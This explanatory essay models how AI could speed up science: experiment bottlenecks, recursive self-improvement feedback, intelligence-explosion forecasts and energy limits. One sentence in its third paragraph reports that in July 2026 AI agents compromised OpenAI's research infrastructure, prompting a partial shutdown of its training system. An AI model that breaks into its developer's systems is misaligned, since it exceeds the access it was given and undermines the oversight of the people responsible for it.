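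But more trials require more patients, nurses, equipment and money. Suppose half of all research spending goes on desk work (reading, thinking, programming and writing) and half on experiments. If AI did the desk work for free, the same budget would pay for twice as many experiments, and the gain would last 16 years. If desk work accounts for 80 per cent of spending, the gain would be fivefold and last 37 years. AI that did only desk work could therefore delay the limit but not remove it, moving it from 2072 to somewhere between 2088 and 2109.

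AI might help laboratories get more results from the same equipment by choosing experiments better. A laboratory that now tests 100 compounds to find one that works could find twice as many if AI narrowed the list to 50. Simulations could replace some tests, and robots could make the others cheaper. The potential gains differ by field. Engineers can already simulate much of a chip before anyone builds it, but nobody can simulate a human body well enough to skip the clinical trial.

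People can also decide to use less AI. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its most capable models, and within a week those models were using 59 per cent less computing power. Researchers made up about 85 per cent of the drop by moving the freed capacity to other models, so total use barely changed. This substitution works only while other models remain available. If AI supplied 88 per cent of the world's research effort and governments had to switch all of it off, technology would improve at 12 per cent of its former rate, or less than 0.2 per cent a year.

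### Whether the 2070s limit still matters

AI research is unusually easy for AI to take over. Its experiments run on computers, the results often arrive within hours or days, and a company can run more by buying more chips. Mathematics needs no experiments, and a program can check the answers. OpenAI's figures are therefore very weak evidence of how soon AI will do much of the work in chemistry or plant breeding.

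Automating AI research alone would not sustain the overall pace of science for long either. If AI research made up 5 per cent of the world's research and AI did all of it, the direct gain would sustain the pace for a little over a year. The main effect on science would come from better AI systems that can work in other fields, including any gains from AI improving AI.

In the calculation that puts the limit at 2072, human effort keeps growing at full speed until that year, so AI doesn't have to supply any research effort before then, and has to supply 35 per cent by 2082. That leaves 46 years for AI to become capable of the rest of research, and in 2026 it went from Erdős's conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis in six months. AI would have less time if human effort is already growing too slowly, as it seems to be in the rich countries, but the share it had to supply would also start low.

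The limit will therefore probably be overtaken before it takes effect. It is too early to call it irrelevant, though, because the results of 2026 are mostly proofs and programs, which don't show that AI can speed up progress in fields that depend on experiments. AI has improved some circuits in chips that are now in production, but there is no sign yet of a general rise in research productivity. If AI becomes good at desk work but remains poor at everything else, science could still run short of researchers, a few decades later than projected.

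One way to test whether AI is supplying useful effort more cheaply than people can is to track the number of new drugs per unit of research effort. Bloom et al. found that this measure halved about every 20 years between 1970 and 2015. If AI is supplying such effort, the measure should stop falling and then rise, though drug trials take so long that this may not be visible until well into the 2030s.

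## Forecasts of 2025 and 2026: faster science without a singularity

If AI learns to do research, it could supply far more effort than science needs to keep its current pace. Progress might then speed up for a while and slow down again, or it might keep speeding up.

### When feedback runs away

AI research effort depends directly on technology, because better algorithms and chips let the same money buy more research. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what this does to the idea production function. If research effort rises in proportion to the level of technology A, then:

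growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

As before, λ measures how much additional effort helps, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating. If β is larger, growth slows down even though AI systems do more and more research. If the two are equal, growth stays constant.

Suppose AI raises technological growth to 15 per cent a year, ten times the usual rate, and the stock of computers then stays the same size. Technology starts at 1, and λ is 1. The table compares a β of 3, roughly the value for the whole American economy, with an invented β of 0.5, for a field where research gets harder slowly.

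| Years | Growth with β = 3 | Technology | Growth with β = 0.5 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1 | 15% | 1 |
| 5 | 6% | 1.6 | 24% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.8% | 2 | 60% | 16 |
| 13 | 3.1% | 2.2 | 600% | 1,600 |
| 30 | 1.5% | 3.2 | – | – |

The surge is over in 30 years if β is 3, but if β is 0.5, the equation's solution reaches infinity after 13 years and four months.

Research effort might also rise faster than technology, for instance if a richer economy buys more chips as well as better ones. With a β of 3, growth would run away only if each 1 per cent improvement in technology raised research effort by more than 3 per cent. That seems unlikely across the whole economy, but more likely in AI software. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software efficiency, which implies a β below λ. The paper gives roughly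 even odds that AI research, once automated, would keep accelerating through software improvements alone.

Ord defines a singularity as a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and he doubts that anyone in the field literally expects one. He also argues that a singularity is mathematically harder to reach than the equation suggests. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system needs time to design, train and test its successor. If that time can't shrink towards zero, the curve never becomes vertical, however large each improvement is.

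He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose a new generation of chips can never take less than three months. Then, after three years and nine months, computers get 16 times faster every year. Nothing in history has grown like that, but the growth rate is constant, so the speed never becomes infinite.

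*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates a reproduction number for AI, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to even more improvement in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. The current speed of AI progress doesn't show whether the number is above 1. Progress can be rapid with a number below 1 if companies keep adding researchers and chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

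### How strong the feedback is now

In September 2026, a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the strength of this feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could accelerate its own progress without any growth in researchers, chips or data. They multiply three quantities:

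feedback = return to research × research gain per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms

They set the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points, so the last quantity is 6.5 in the units of their formula. The feedback therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

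Cunningham and colleagues know least about the productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly help engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make the engineers roughly ten times as productive.

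Even a gain of 9 per cent per point gives a feedback of about 0.6, so each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. The series adds up to about 2.4 times the original improvement. By this arithmetic, as long as companies kept adding people and chips at the same rate, the feedback would make AI progress about 2.4 times as fast but would not cause a singularity.

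The conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is assumed to grow. The paper uses threefold growth a year but also cites estimates of tenfold and 2.5-fold. With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the engineers' estimate passes it. With 2.5-fold growth, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. The economists also expect the gain per point to increase, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The evidence seems to suggest that the feedback is probably not strong enough yet, but it gives little confidence about next year.

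Forecasters have also been cautious about an acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because AI systems could build their successors without help even if each one improved on the last by less.

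### Tasks that stay slow

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens when machines take over some tasks but not others. If the remaining tasks are essential, they eventually limit total output, however cheap the automated tasks become.

A research project might take 100 days, with 90 spent on reading, programming and analysis and 10 on an experiment that nobody can speed up.

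| AI's speed at the 90 days of work | Days for that work | Days for the experiment | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times as fast | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 times as fast | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Instant and free | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When 90 per cent of the work takes no time, the project goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in AI can speed it up. Most of the benefit comes early. Once AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people, making it infinitely fast saves less than 1 per cent of the project's original time.

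Weak links can turn runaway growth into a temporary surge. The earlier case with a β of 0.5 reached infinity in 13 years. If slow tasks prevent research effort from rising above ten times its starting level, then after about nine years growth peaks at 47 per cent a year. Research keeps getting harder while effort stays flat, so growth falls to 14 per cent a decade later and continues to decline.

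Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" within AI research itself. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. AI may also be much better at improving code that it can test cheaply than at inventing a new model design, which takes an expensive training run to test. They also consider it plausible that AI will improve faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, while most of the economy is little affected.

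How much the slow tasks limit the speed-up is an empirical question. Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates AI's effect on a research field from the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The table is based on the strongest kind of bottleneck, in which nothing can replace the ten-day experiment. If better simulations cut the experiment to five days, the maximum speed-up doubles to twentyfold. For effort to keep growing in this way, AI would have to keep taking over parts of the remaining work. Halving the remaining work every year would double research output every year, but each half is presumably harder to automate than the last.

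### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. That decade would begin soon after AI systems can together do as much research as all human researchers, which they expect within 20 years and possibly much sooner.

They begin with how many AI systems the world can run. The cost of running a system of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run them has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by at most 4 per cent. They don't assume that this pace will last. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger, advances in AI do not speed up further advances, and AI research effort grows only fivefold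 a year, which still multiplies it by about ten million in a decade.

They then ask how much effort a century of progress requires. With λ set at 0.75 and β at 2.4, growth of 4 per cent a year in research effort improves technology by 1.25 per cent a year. For progress to be ten times as fast, effort has to jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10, and then grow by about 40 per cent a year.

They put the total increase at 600-fold or more, which looks somewhat low. A century of progress makes research just as much harder whether it takes ten years or 100. Growth of 4 per cent a year for a century multiplies effort by 50, while ten years at 40 per cent multiplies it by only 29. Using 50 brings the total to about 1,100-fold, close to the round 1,000 they use later. Without the initial jump, effort growing at a steady rate would have to rise about 2,700-fold. All of these figures are far smaller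 than ten million. By their calculation, the conservative scenario yields more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

None of this requires endless acceleration. If research effort grows fivefold every year, the same equation has technological growth rising to about 50 per cent a year and staying there. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires growth of only 12.5 per cent a year. The paper accepts that any feedback between AI and its own software must eventually level off, but argues that there is a lot of room for improvement first, since today's language models may need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does.

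The argument is most vulnerable on experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for them by treating research as a mixture of thinking and physical resources:

research effort = thinking^0.7 × physical resources^0.3

In this formula, more thinking always helps, and a thousandfold increase produces 126 times as much research with no new laboratories. If physical work instead makes up 30 per cent of every project and nothing can replace it, even unlimited thinking speeds research up only 3.3-fold. A century of progress in a decade would then require many more laboratories. The formula assumes that extra thinking can make up for limited physical work, but whether it can is the question at issue in the weak-link argument.

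The paper justifies this choice by arguing that AI could reanalyse old data, simulate some experiments and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the others. It also raises the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for physical delays. These points are reasonable and may be enough in chemistry or materials science, but they are less convincing for a drug that must be tested for five years to find out whether it prevents heart disease.

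They also argue that slow fields do not limit the average, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and theoretical economics could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. That may be true if progress means new ideas, but it is much less true of economy-wide productivity, in which a field counts according to how much people spend on it. They themselves mention that when a sector becomes more productive, its share of the economy can shrink, as farming's did.

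### Counting AI systems as researchers

The 25-fold and 4 per cent figures are growth rates, so their effect on total research depends on how much AI does at the start. If AI starts by doing 1 per cent as much research as people do, 25-fold annual growth raises the total by 24 per cent in the first year and to about seven times its original level by the end of the second.

It also assumes that research effort rises in line with the number of AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this reasonable but admit there is room for disagreement. A million copies of one system might have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, in which case the millionth would add much less than a human researcher with a different education. But AI systems could also become more capable, which the 25-fold figure leaves out.

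One of the paper's footnotes gives a more damaging objection from the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose that many people can work on some research tasks at once, but other tasks have to be done in order. A growing population of AI researchers finishes the parallel tasks first, leaving less and less for additional researchers to do. One way to model this is to let the growth rate of technology rise with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises the growth rate from 1.5 per cent to only 19.6 per cent. That is still 13 times the old rate, but the calculation leaves out the rising difficulty of research. The authors concede that with this included, "the case no longer seems clear".

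Cunningham and colleagues, including Trammell, also question the trend in algorithms that such forecasts extrapolate. Many recent algorithmic improvements have worked best in very large models. If better algorithms help only when companies also use more computing power, AI researchers can't keep improving AI indefinitely on the computers they already have.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues more broadly that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence needs unusually strong evidence, because such growth is rare and tends to run into obstacles. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, some step in the process to become a bottleneck, and physical limits to restrict hardware. He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in what computers can do. The philosopher David Chalmers had assumed that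 a more intelligent system would be better at designing its successor by at least the same proportion. Thorstad finds no good reason to believe this would hold through many generations.

Thorstad is right that nobody has shown it, but his point about linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. A score that rises by 15 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute is growing linearly, yet if each point raised research productivity by 20 per cent, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration would hold. Thorstad's point about ideas depends on β, which seems to be much lower for software than for crops or drugs. His arguments are therefore good reasons to doubt a singularity in the whole economy, but weaker reasons to doubt a period of acceleration in AI.

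### Davidson's explosive-growth scenario

In his 2021 report, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30 per cent a year, about ten times its recent rate. In his account, greater wealth would pay for more AI systems to do the inventing, as it had once supported more human inventors.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, developed this into a model with several research sectors. Better software can speed up research on hardware and vice versa, and higher output finances more research in all sectors. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop would be enough. In one simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and just 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity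 within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

Six years is a startling result from 5 per cent automation, but it comes mostly from assuming that software research is fully automated, and OpenAI's agents still needed frequent human help in 2026. The simulation models what would happen after a breakthrough, but doesn't predict when the breakthrough would come.

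Trammell and Korinek conclude in their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that automating research may not transform growth by itself. They are more confident that automating production would, because machines that build machines could multiply without any new ideas. In an example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of factories do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75 per cent every two years, or 32 per cent a year, which is just above Davidson's threshold. The rate stays constant until land, materials or energy run short, so growth can be explosive by his definition without being a singularity. Such an economy could also build the laboratories that AI researchers would otherwise lack.

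### Energy

Growth in chips and factories requires energy, and the supply on Earth has a ceiling. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when energy use would reach several physical limits:

years left = ln(limit / present use) / yearly growth rate

The world uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 8,600 times as much. Energy use would equal all of that sunlight in about 300 years if it grew by 3 per cent a year, and in about 60 years if it grew by 15 per cent. Fusion would not remove the problem, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Waste heat from fusion or other sources on Earth would heat the planet's surface to the boiling point of water in 333 years at 3 per cent growth and 67 years at 15 per cent.

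The 67-year figure is too alarming as a forecast. It applies AI's growth rate to all the world's energy use, but AI used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves project that AI's demand for electricity would not equal all other demand combined until about 2050. They also say that higher electricity prices and more efficient chips could slow its growth.

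Boiling is also a very generous limit. By the same formula, waste heat would warm the planet by three degrees once energy use reached about 250 times its present level, which would take 185 years at 3 per cent annual growth or 37 years at 15 per cent. This estimate leaves out melting ice, water vapour and other effects that would add to the warming.

These limits rule out centuries of exponential growth in energy use, but not a century of progress in a decade. Ten years of growth at 15 per cent a year would raise energy use about fourfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2 per cent of the world's oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use today. Difficulty getting permission to build may limit growth long before the supply of sunlight does. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American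 data-centre projects.

### The slowdown afterwards

A temporary acceleration would use up easier discoveries sooner. Suppose, purely for illustration, that science runs at ten times its normal pace from 2040 to 2050, and that research effort then stays at the level it has reached. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for λ and β, progress would continue like this:

| Year | Yearly growth of technology | Progress since 2040, in years at the normal rate |
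|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 12.5% | 100 |
| 2060 | 3.1% | 146 |
| 2080 | 1.25% | 177 |
| 2100 | 0.8% | 192 |

Progress would fall back to its normal rate in 2080 and keep slowing. Without AI, science would run short of people within a range of dates that includes 2080, if the rest of the world could raise its share of researchers only to Denmark's level. The acceleration would hardly change the date, but by then the world would have 177 years' worth of new technology instead of 40.

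The slowdown happens only if research effort stops growing. If AI effort grew by 4 per cent a year after 2050, a tiny fraction of its recent growth rate, progress would settle at the normal rate. Its energy use could not also grow by 4 per cent a year for more than a couple of centuries on Earth, so further growth in effort would eventually have to come from more efficient computing.

Science would also come to depend on AI. Suppose that the world switched off its AI researchers in 2050 and had as many human researchers as it has now. After a century of additional discoveries, they would improve technology by only about 0.06 per cent a year, a twentieth of the normal rate. Restoring that rate without AI would take about 50 times as many people, or some 480 million researchers. That is nearly one worker in eight, about seven times the share in Denmark today.
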